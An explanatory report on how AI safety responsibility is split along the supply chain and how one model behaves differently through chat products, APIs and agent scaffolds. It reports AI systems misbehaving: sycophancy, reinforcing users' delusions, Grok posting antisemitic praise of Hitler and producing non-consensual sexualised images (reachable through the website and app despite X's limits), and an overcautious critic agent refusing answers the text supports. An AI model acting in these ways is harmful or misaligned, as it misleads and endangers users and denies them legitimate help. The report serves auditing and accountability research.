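# Where Responsibility for AI Safety Falls When One Model Is Reached Through Chatbots, APIs and Agents

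## Models, access modes and the AI supply chain

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A company trains it on a very large amount of writing and then lets others use it. Most people encounter it in a product such as a chatbot, a shop's help desk, a programming assistant or a toy. One model may underlie thousands of products, many of them made by firms that had no part in training it. When such a product gives dangerous advice, or ranks job applicants lower because of their names, the fault may lie in the model, in which case other products that use the model may well share it. Alternatively, a firm later in the supply chain may have introduced the fault.

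Experiments can help tell these cases apart, but they do not settle who should be responsible for the harm. Even if only the firm that trained a model can remove a flaw from it, a legislature may have good reason to have the injured customer seek compensation from the shop, which chose the product and took her money.

### From model to system

Strictly speaking, a model is the trained network alone. It consists of weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training produces. A system is the model plus everything through which people use it. Lawmakers have found it hard to separate the two. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of existing definitions, found that definitions of a model are sparse and often derived from the definition of a system. This is awkward for laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which gives separate obligations to suppliers of models and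 suppliers of systems.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how a system is built up in layers. The developer first adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large collection of text. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its output, partly to make it helpful and partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. Lin stresses that this stage changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge. Safety training therefore changes the model itself rather than adding a separate filter, and its effects go wherever the weights go, although someone who holds the weights can train some of those effects away. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model does not learn from its conversations, though a chatbot may seem to.

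Everything else is outside the weights. A system prompt is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Filters are separate programs that inspect incoming messages or outgoing answers and block what breaks a rule. A firm can add or remove them without retraining anything. Tools let the system search the web, query a database or make a payment. Their effect can be large. Lin cites GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whose factual accuracy on the FreshQA test rose by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent when the system added retrieved material to the prompt, with no change to the model.

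Memory causes more confusion, because the word can refer to information held in several places. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training text. The context holds the conversation so far and any documents the system has added. The product may also store logs, user profiles and files, and add them to the context when they seem relevant. Only the information in the weights stays with the model when it is used in a different product. The last part is the interface, which includes buttons, warnings and perhaps an age check.

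Developers deliberately stack protections across these layers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this strategy, called defence-in-depth, as placing safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The strategy is needed because sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A route to the model that omits the outer layers is protected only by the inner ones.

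The layers also complicate testing. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), most audits either examine the model in isolation or treat the finished application as a black box. Because behaviour compounds across connected components, a system can be unsafe even if its model passes testing on its own, and a failed test of the whole system does not show which component to fix.

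### Four ways to reach a model

In a chat product such as ChatGPT, one company usually runs everything from the model's weights to the user interface. An API (application programming interface) lets another firm's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The weights stay on the seller's servers, and the buyer writes the system prompt and builds the interface.

An agent program adds a scaffold, the code that splits a goal into steps, calls tools and feeds the results back to the model until the job is done. According to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the difference is that the agent chooses how to reach the goal the human user sets. It can also bring in other AI systems as assistants, and it acts directly on the outside world. Lastly, a developer may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

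| Access mode | Who can see the conversations | Who can change the behaviour | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The company that runs it, and the user | The company, at every layer; the user, through prompts and settings | The company |
| API | The firm hosting the model; the firm that built the product | The developer and host, through the weights, version and host's filters; the builder, through its system prompt, tools and own filters | The host can cut off the builder; the builder can cut off its customers |
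| Agent program | Whoever runs the scaffold; the model's host; the operator of each outside tool, for the requests it receives | All those with control over the model behind it, plus the scaffold's author; the user, through the goal and permissions | The host, the scaffold's operator or the user; an outside service can refuse the agent's requests |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy, but not the developer | Anyone with a copy, including by retraining it | Nobody, for copies already in circulation; a host can close only its own service |

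These are technical powers, and a contract or privacy law may forbid a firm from using them. The modes also overlap. An agent may reach its model through an API or run a downloaded copy, and some hosts let API customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes). For such cases, *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) offers more precise terms for which parts of a model a developer shares, with which group, and what that group may do with them.

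Unlike other forms of access, releasing a model's weights for download is permanent. Kembery and colleagues point out that nobody can retract a model once copies have spread, and that the developer and regulators can no longer see who uses it and how. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a notice from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. But Kembery and colleagues warn that restricting access can concentrate power in a few companies and delay safety research that needs deep access to a model.

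### One complaint and five parties

An invented case shows how the work divides. A model developer trains a model, and the people who rate its answers tend to prefer agreeable ones, which leaves it slightly too ready to give users the reply they hope for. A cloud company acts as host: it runs the model on its servers and sells access through an API. A small software firm, the system builder, turns this into a customer-service assistant. It writes a system prompt asking for warm replies that resolve the matter in one conversation, and it connects the assistant to a store of documents. A furniture shop subscribes, uploads its returns policy and puts the assistant on its website. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. (EU law uses "deployer" in this sense and calls the builder a "provider"; Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the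 middle.)

A customer, the user, receives a sofa with a cracked leg. According to the assistant's reply, she has sixty days to return it, but the shop's policy allows thirty. She returns it on day forty-five, the shop refuses a refund, and she complains.

Each party can see only part of what it would need to work out what went wrong. The shop can read the transcript and check which policy it uploaded, but it cannot see the builder's prompt. The builder can see its prompt and the passage that the document search returned, but it cannot see the weights and may not know whether the host switched to a new version of the model last month. The developer may know from its own tests that the model is too agreeable, but it has never heard of the shop.

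Where else the fault appears can help identify its cause. If the fault lies in the weights, other firms' assistants on the same model should make similar mistakes. If it lies in the builder's prompt, it should affect that builder's clients, and if it comes from a stale document, it should affect only this shop. The causes can also combine. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, explains that each organisation can add a prompt but sees only its own, so a firm that notices bias cannot tell whether its own prompt, someone else's or the combination produced it.

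In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) concludes that complaints need a way back up the chain to whichever supplier can fix the problem. Brown distinguishes systems built in-house, those that rely on another company's API, and those that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. A firm that builds its system in-house can investigate every layer itself, but a small business at the customer-facing end of a longer chain may lack the power, access or skill to do so.

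### The algorithmic supply chain

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) sets out the general idea behind this example. It starts from the problem of "many hands", in which it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this problem to computing in 1996, when a software company typically assembled components into a product and shipped it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that online services have changed the problem, because suppliers now run and control their components on their own servers, and data flows between them each time someone uses the product. They define an algorithmic supply chain as one in which several actors contribute to the production, deployment, use and functioning of an AI technology.

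The two most important consequences for safety are that faults spread downstream and that firms have a limited view of the chain. If a face-recognition service performs badly on some demographic groups, every application that relies on it has the same weakness. Each firm can see only a step or two along the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. Assessing a risk properly requires knowing both how a model was made and how people will use it, and often no single firm knows both. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that regulation based on risk management is arguably unsuited to such chains.

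That conclusion seems too strong. The paper's argument rests on the structure of the industry, not on a measure of how often assessments fail for lack of information. The horizon also results partly from commercial choices, and rules can move it. Cobbe and colleagues themselves mention tracking data flows and requiring AI suppliers to check who their customers are, as banks must, but they doubt that such measures would reach far. Still, the basic observation has held up. Three years later, Reed and colleagues found the same split, in which developers know a model's failure modes and users know the setting where a failure would cause harm.

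The word "chain" is also a simplification. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for links between organisations, starting with 36 developers of large models, and found a network of about 9,700 actors. Many have several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, supplies models to other firms and operates a chatbot. The map omits private deals, which do not appear in public documents.

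### Testing whether a behaviour persists

Persistence is the extent to which a measured behaviour, such as the sofa mistake, keeps its direction and size when people reach the same model by another access mode. Suppose a model reached through an API scores otherwise identical CVs six points higher when they carry a man's name. If the gap is five points in the chat product, the bias has largely persisted. If the gap is one point, the bias has kept its direction but lost most of its size. If women's names score three points higher, the bias has reversed.

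A fair comparison of access modes has to hold the model version fixed, which is difficult. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results from August and October 2025 for the same OpenAI API endpoint, the named address to which software sends its requests. The test used simulated conversations with users showing signs of delusion. In August, the model's harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing the delusion, outweighed protective ones roughly tenfold, but in October the protective ones outweighed the harmful ones by a similar margin. If a researcher had tested the API in August and the chat product in October, this change over time would have looked like a difference between access modes.

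Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, give a good example of comparing access routes. They sent identical questions to chat products and the matching APIs, in fresh sessions with personalisation off. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. Because a language model's answers vary from one try to the next, they repeated each question five times and calculated how often two runs by the same route agreed. That figure is needed to distinguish a difference between routes from ordinary variation.

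They also stripped the formatting from the answers and scored them all with one procedure. This matters because human graders can disagree. Kirgis and colleagues found that two people grading the same conversations agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviours. If one person had graded the chat transcripts and another the API transcripts, differences between the graders could have been mistaken for differences between the products.

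In simplified notation, Wang and colleagues then fitted

score = β₀ + β₁x + γ₀ + γ₁x + u + v

where x is 1 for the API and 0 for chat. The terms γ₀, u and v allow for some benchmarks, systems and questions producing higher scores than others, which leaves β₁ as the average gap between the routes. The term γ₁x lets the gap differ from one benchmark to another. That is a sensible precaution, since large gaps in opposite directions can average out to nothing.

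Wang and colleagues found gaps between the two routes, but their test cannot show which layer caused them. Matching the inputs controls only what the tester types, and a chat product may add a hidden system prompt. They also could not confirm that the weights behind the two routes were identical, which they treat as their central limitation. Open-weight models largely remove this doubt, because a researcher can keep the same weights and change everything around them. Studies of closed models should at least state which route they used. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes the access mode and the exact API name and version, because access modes may influence responses.

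### Three kinds of obligation

Suppose testing traces the sofa mistake to the weights. That still leaves open what each firm owes, and to whom.

A legal duty set in advance applies before anyone comes to harm. A statute might require a firm to test a product or keep records, and a regulator might penalise the firm for not doing so even if nothing went wrong. The regimes that Reed and colleagues studied follow the same pattern, in which a firm identifies the risks, puts safeguards in place, watches for failures and corrects them. This assumes that the firm under the duty can foresee and control the risks, but in a supply chain the firm that can foresee a risk tends not to be the one that can control it.

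Liability arises after harm, when a court or tribunal decides who must compensate the injured person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin describes, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. But liability is not automatic. Reed and colleagues note that when a machine fails or a human agent goes astray, the law's response depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took.

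A contractual duty comes from a promise and generally binds only those who made it. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI suppliers offering take-it-or-leave-it terms that disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services and let them change or withdraw those services. Such terms do not always prevail. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently looked at who actually controls the processing, whatever the contract says.

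In the furniture shop example, these obligations could fall on different companies. The customer claims against the shop, which ran the assistant and refused the refund. Whether the shop can recover the money from the builder depends on their contract, and the builder's own contract with the host may exclude the loss. A law might also have required the developer to test for over-agreeable answers before release, and the developer could be in breach of it even if no refund dispute had arisen.

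## One model through a chat window and an API

A developer with a duty to test its model will usually do so through an API, as will most outside researchers, because a program can then send thousands of questions and record every answer. But most of the public uses a chat product. If a model behaved the same way through both, an API test that found no problems would also hold for the chat product.

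In an early comparison, a reporter at the news outlet Proof News asked Anthropic's model Claude whether climate change was a hoax. Claude answered through the API that there were reasonable arguments on several sides, but in Anthropic's own chatbot it firmly rejected the idea. Anthropic and Meta had also told the outlet that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs, so a firm building a voter guide on either API would have had to supply its own safeguards. Several research groups have since made larger comparisons.

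### Sensitive questions to Gemini and ChatGPT

In *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether chat websites filter more heavily than APIs. They wrote 100 statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics such as violence and drugs. These included a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square and a statement of hatred toward Jews. During one week in October 2025, they submitted each prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, once through the website and once through the API.

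Judges then compared the two answers to each statement and decided which was more "moderated", meaning that it refused, redirected the user, left out detail or carried more warnings. Two of the researchers judged together, and two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, each judged separately. The table gives the number of statements, out of 100, on which a judge found one route stricter. In the rest, the judge saw equal moderation or none.

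| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | GPT-5: website stricter | GPT-5: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. All six comparisons point that way, but four are too close to support the conclusion strongly. The human annotators found a difference on only ten Gemini statements and four GPT-5 statements. Even GPT-4o's split of 18 to 9 for Gemini is weak evidence, because 27 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight.

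Only Claude Haiku found a large gap. Its gap was largest on GPT-5, where its verdicts matched those of the human annotators on just 14 per cent of the statements. Agreement on moderation was low throughout, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.04 to 0.28, where 0 means two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they agree perfectly. The low agreement may be partly due to the definition of moderation, which includes disclaimers as well as refusals. GPT-5's website answers were about twice as long as its API answers, and a longer answer has more room for disclaimers.

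The study's other evidence comes from a classifier, a smaller model that labels one answer at a time as moderated or not. It labelled 82 per cent of website answers as moderated and 58 per cent of API answers. That gap comes entirely from ChatGPT, with 86 per cent for the website and 26 per cent for the API. For Gemini, the classifier labelled more API answers as moderated, 89 per cent against 78 per cent for the website, which contradicts all three judges.

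The study's design raises further doubts. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no harmless statements for comparison. If ChatGPT's website also adds caveats to answers about cooking, its caveats about religion are not evidence of a filter for sensitive topics. They also asked each question only once by each route, so they could not measure ordinary variation between answers. Finally, they put the sentence that introduced every question in the system prompt on the API but in the user's message on the website.

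The study makes it likely that GPT-5's website answers differed from its API answers in length, and probably in caution. Lipphardt and colleagues go further and describe a two-tier system, in which people with the skill and money to use an API get franker answers than everyone else. Their Gemini results do not support that claim.

### An injury reported by voice, text and API

Protection can also mean stepping in, as when a chatbot tells an injured person to see a doctor. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a single invented account of about 120 words. The speaker has confronted someone for using her perfume without asking. They push each other, and the speaker falls down the stairs and gets a bump on her forehead. She doesn't say how bad the injury is. British clinical guidance says that anyone with concerns after a head injury should seek medical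 advice, which provides an outside standard for judging the answers.

Lee and colleagues presented the account to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in three ways: as speech through an API, as speech to each company's app, and as text typed into the app. They collected 30 answers for each combination, 360 in all, and coded whether each answer told the user to get medical care and whether it asked if she was safe or hurt.

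| Model family | Medical care: API | Medical care: voice app | Medical care: text app | Safety question: API | Safety question: voice app | Safety question: text app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Every answer by API or in typed chat recommended medical care, but some spoken answers from every company did not. Length cannot fully explain the difference, although three of the four companies' spoken answers were much shorter than their typed ones. GPT's spoken answers were about as long as its typed ones (a median of 113 words against 118), yet nine of the thirty spoken answers omitted the advice. Gemini's API answers were as short as its spoken ones and always included it.

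The zeros for safety questions are the most striking result and the hardest to interpret, because Lee and colleagues tested different models through the API and the app. For Google, the API answers came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the app answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's API used a dedicated audio model, while its app used GPT-5.6 Terra. The xAI models also differed. The API models may ask fewer questions even when used through an app.

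Only Claude Sonnet 5 appeared under the same name in both the chat app and the API. But Anthropic's API did not accept sound, so the researchers sent Claude a transcript with measurements of pitch, pauses and loudness, which a frightened person would be unlikely to write. OpenAI's results have two more problems. Eight of the thirty API answers hit a length limit and broke off, possibly before a closing question, and the app answers came from a task-oriented interface instead of the ordinary chat window.

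The finding that the apps gave less medical advice when users spoke than when they typed is better supported, because Lee and colleagues list the same model names for both modes of each app. A company could still run different versions under the same name. The study also used only one story in one language, so it cannot show how often people with other injuries would not get the advice.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, give reason to doubt that API access in itself makes a model ask users fewer questions. They put 50 real patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the OpenAI API three times each, using the same named model version in both. With GPT-5.3, 76 per cent of ChatGPT's answers asked the user for more information, compared with 54 per cent of the API's. With GPT-5.4, which ran with web search and extended reasoning, the order reversed, with 52 per cent for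 ChatGPT and 77 per cent for the API.

The medical content of the answers changed much less than their manner. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each answer added to the patient's question, then calculated what share of the concepts in two answers appeared in both. For GPT-5.3, the average was 0.615 when the answers came from different routes and 0.653 when they came from the same one, so asking twice through the same route produced almost as much variation as switching routes. This pattern would make sense if medical knowledge is stored in the weights and a product's instructions mainly shape tone and format, but Pu and colleagues could not see those instructions.

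They also tested ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT meant for medical questions. It asked for more information in 91 per cent of answers. But it switched on for only 42 of the 50 questions, and the other eight were all about someone else's health. A parent asking about a sick child might therefore have got ordinary ChatGPT without noticing.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

None of these researchers could look inside the products. The problems with Grok, the model and chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, are informative because xAI explained one of them in some detail. People can use Grok on its own website and app, through an API, or on the social network X, which Musk also controls. On X, users tag the Grok account in a public thread and it replies there. No outside firm stood between the model and these users, so nobody could blame a supplier or a customer.

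On July 8, 2025, the Grok account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), mentioned training and updating the model. Days later, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company instead said that an update late on July 7 to code upstream of the bot had restored discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

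xAI searched for the harmful lines by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these led the bot to join in when a thread was full of hateful posts. The company said the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

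On this account, the fault that set off the posts was in the bot, not in the underlying model. A firm using the same model through the API with its own system prompt would not have received the three lines. A researcher testing the API on July 8 could have found nothing wrong while the bot was publicly praising Hitler.

But "independent" is too strong a word. The three lines call for bluntness, a matching tone and an engaging style, which many firms might want from a chatbot, and they don't mention Jews or Hitler. Yet xAI said that they had steered Grok to ignore its core values. A model's training partly determines how easily it gives way to such instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, judged that Grok's training and source material had probably contributed to the posts. She also pointed to another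 instruction, added to Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

Separating the two causes would require testing the same model with different instructions and different models with the same instructions. xAI described the first kind of test, which can show which lines triggered the posts but not whether a better-trained model would have avoided the posts given the same lines. That question matters to API customers because a weakness in the weights would affect them too. The builder of the furniture shop's assistant, who asked for warm replies, could trigger it without meaning any harm.

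Grok had also engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on May 14. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. In July, members of Congress wrote to xAI to ask what checks it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). If xAI's explanations are right, Grok's instructions were at fault twice in two months. Testing a model before release does little to predict how it will behave after its instructions are edited.

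### Limits on Grok's image editing

The second Grok incident began in December 2025, when xAI introduced an image-editing feature that worked as designed. Users on X began asking the bot to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that within weeks Grok had produced millions of sexualised images of real people, including children.

The restrictions that followed depended on how people reached Grok. On January 9, 2026, X began requiring a paid subscription to make and edit images with Grok, while the separate Grok app still let people generate them free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, which the broadcaster DW reported applied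 to all users, paying or not. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, but only "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", as quoted in *X says Grok will no longer edit images of real people*. The quoted commitments did not mention Grok's own website, its separate app or the API.

Journalists soon found that the restrictions on Grok's image generation depended on how people reached it. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reports that journalists with free accounts on Grok's website removed the clothing from two pictures of men without meeting any restriction. In Britain, the app asked for a year of birth and then produced the image. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit group in Paris, told the magazine that the website could generate nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot". Reuters later found that the flood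 of such images from the public account had subsided, but that the Grok chatbot still produced them, even after reporters warned that the people shown were vulnerable or would feel humiliated. These tests used the website, the app and the chatbot, so they do not show what API customers could do.

The simplest explanation is that xAI left the model's abilities in place and blocked their use on X. Removing them from the weights would have removed them everywhere those weights ran, though outsiders cannot confirm that every product used the same weights.

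Even on X, the block let some sexualised images through. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026, all after the new limits. Grok had generated an image in some 50,000 of the conversations they could analyse. Using an open-weight model and human annotators, they estimated that about 1,500 of these (3 per cent) produced a sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The true figure may be higher, since more than 1,400 further conversations had images the researchers could no longer retrieve, some of which X may have removed.

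Most of the successful requests were for gradual edits. About 60 per cent asked for more revealing clothes and 42 per cent for the removal of clothing or more nudity, with some requests counted under both. Only 5 per cent asked for swimwear, the example in X's announcement. Perhaps the block caught requests for bikinis and missed other wordings, but Fontana and colleagues have no comparable count from before January to confirm this.

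They also explain how the surface added to the harm. Making such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere. On X the photograph is often already in the thread, and Grok's answer is itself a public post, so one reply does all four. An API that returned the same picture to a programmer would not have published it. The European Commission's investigation of X, opened in early 2026, accordingly concerns the risks of building Grok into the platform. (The EU's ban on "nudification" apps belongs with the AI Act, which a later section covers.)

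### Auditing a chatbot through its API

Existing comparisons suggest that chatbots and APIs do not differ by a known, steady amount that would let a researcher audit a chatbot with only API access. Wang and colleagues, whose matched design the previous section described, compared seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap varied widely.

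The largest average gap was in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues took posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each with a version that reversed who was at fault. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is being sycophantic. On average, models did this for about 21 per cent of pairs through the API and 33 per cent in the chat products. Claude Haiku 4.5 did it for 27 per cent through the API and 56 per cent in the chat product, so a company or regulator relying on the API figure would have put the chat product's rate at about half its true level. GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better in the chat product than through the API, though the difference could be due to chance.

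Kirgis and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. In their simulated conversations with deluded users, GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT, on a scale that combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is. It also suggested outside help about one-fortieth as often through the API. An API audit would therefore have made the chat product look much worse than it was. The gap for GPT-4o shrank as conversations went on and closed after about fifteen turns. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API than in ChatGPT. These figures are rough, with only fourteen conversations per condition, but the gap varied enough by model and conversation length to rule out a standard correction that auditors could apply to API results.

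Auditors might instead try to rebuild the chat product from the API. Wang and colleagues gave the API system prompts that people had shared online as the chat products' own. With these prompts, the API's answers varied from run to run about as much as the chat products' did, but the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference either. The shared prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment does not rule out the real ones as a cause. Hidden filters, or sending some requests to other models, could also contribute.

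Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, rebuilt a different layer, the moderation filter. OpenAI offers this filter as a separate service, and earlier research suggested that ChatGPT runs both the user's message and the model's answer through it. They therefore sent the same text to the filter and to a GPT model, and counted it as blocked if either rejected it. This method shows which layer blocked the text, but it can include only layers that the company makes available and auditors know about. Nobody could have rebuilt the Grok bot of July 8 this way, because xAI had not intended to include the old instructions.

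Testing the chat product directly avoids these problems but is slow. Kirgis and colleagues' assistants copied messages back and forth by hand, and Lipphardt and colleagues did the same after their automation failed on the websites. Terms of service may also forbid automated use. API audits are still the right evidence for a firm that buys API access. As the missing election safeguards show, good test results for the chatbot can mislead such a firm.

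Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers programmable access to the product as consumers receive it, including features such as connected medical records. Outsiders could then test the whole product at scale, though they would still need access to the separate layers to find the cause of a fault. For now, only the company that runs a chat product can both test it at scale and find the cause of its faults, which is a practical reason to make that company responsible for testing it, even when another firm trained the model.

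## One model inside different agent programs

A chat product usually passes the user's question to the model nearly unchanged. In an agent program, the scaffold may split the question first, so many of the calls to the model never include the original. A firm that builds an agent therefore needs to know whether safety scores from direct API tests still hold inside its scaffold.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six leading models, first directly through an API and then inside three scaffolds. Four were closed or commercial (GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro), and the other two were DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the 60,112 scored answers, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

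The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard test sets. The first three are multiple-choice. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about a short passage. TruthfulQA includes popular misconceptions as wrong answers. In the sycophancy set, a user describes her views and then asks for an opinion, and the model passes if it does not simply agree with her. The fourth benchmark contains 375 harmless requests, which a model should answer, and 125 dangerous ones, which it should refuse.

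### Three scaffolds and one question

Here is an invented question in the style of BBQ. An older and a younger colleague both tried the new payroll software. Who found it difficult: (A) the older colleague, (B) the younger colleague, or (C) not enough information? The right answer is C.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", has the model write down a thought, use a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. The model might search the passage for any mention of difficulty, find none and answer C.

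The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, which is a second call to the same model with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements. If the first agent answers A and the critic objects that the passage does not support A, the first agent may revise its answer once.

In map-reduce, one call breaks the task into sub-questions, separate calls (workers) each answer one, and a last call combines the results. One worker might list the passage's details about each colleague, while another considers who tends to struggle with new software.

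The models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time when asked directly, 75.1 per cent with ReAct and 75.0 per cent with the critic. Both drops are within the margin of 2 percentage points that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. With map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6 per cent, or about one more failure for every 14 questions. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the drop is still 5.6 points when Opus's results are excluded.

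### How map-reduce loses the answer options

In map-reduce, the planning call receives the whole question, including any answer options such as A, B and C, and writes sub-questions that seldom include those options. Gringras recorded the text passed between calls in 150 map-reduce runs, some of them on questions without options. Options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the planning call, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

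In the payroll example, the worker asked who tends to struggle with new software isn't told that "not enough information" is a possible answer, and it may reply that older people do. The last call receives the original question and its options, but it also receives that confident reply and may choose A.

To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five of the models. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

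| Model | Direct API | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered nearly all of the loss for Opus, about two-thirds for DeepSeek and Mistral, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery.

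A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. When every worker received the whole question with its options, the models gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100, the same number as when Gringras asked them directly. Dividing the work among several calls did no overall harm as long as each call included the full question.

Scaffold developers can therefore fix much of this fault without changing the model. In a small trial on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, whose workers do see the original question, lost 4. A buyer who knew only that both products used map-reduce could not have predicted this difference.

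### What the averages hide

The averages for ReAct and the critic are near zero partly because gains and losses cancel out. The table shows the change from the direct API in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent with critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Answering and refusing correctly | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
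| All four together | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On BBQ, the critic did almost as much damage as map-reduce, but of a different kind. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on passages that contain the answer, and rose slightly, from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent, on passages that leave the matter open. The critic seems to have led the models to answer "not enough information" even when the passage was clear, which is excessive caution more than prejudice. With map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to the open passages rose from 2.7 to 28.9 per cent. That difference would matter a great deal to an employer, though neither result measures demographic bias in an agent's actual decisions, such as whom to shortlist.

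The wording of the critic's instructions probably matters more than the number of steps. Gringras built chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently they told the model to look for bias. The mildest version moved BBQ scores by no more than 4 points in any model. The most insistent version lowered scores in all six models, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22 for Mistral.

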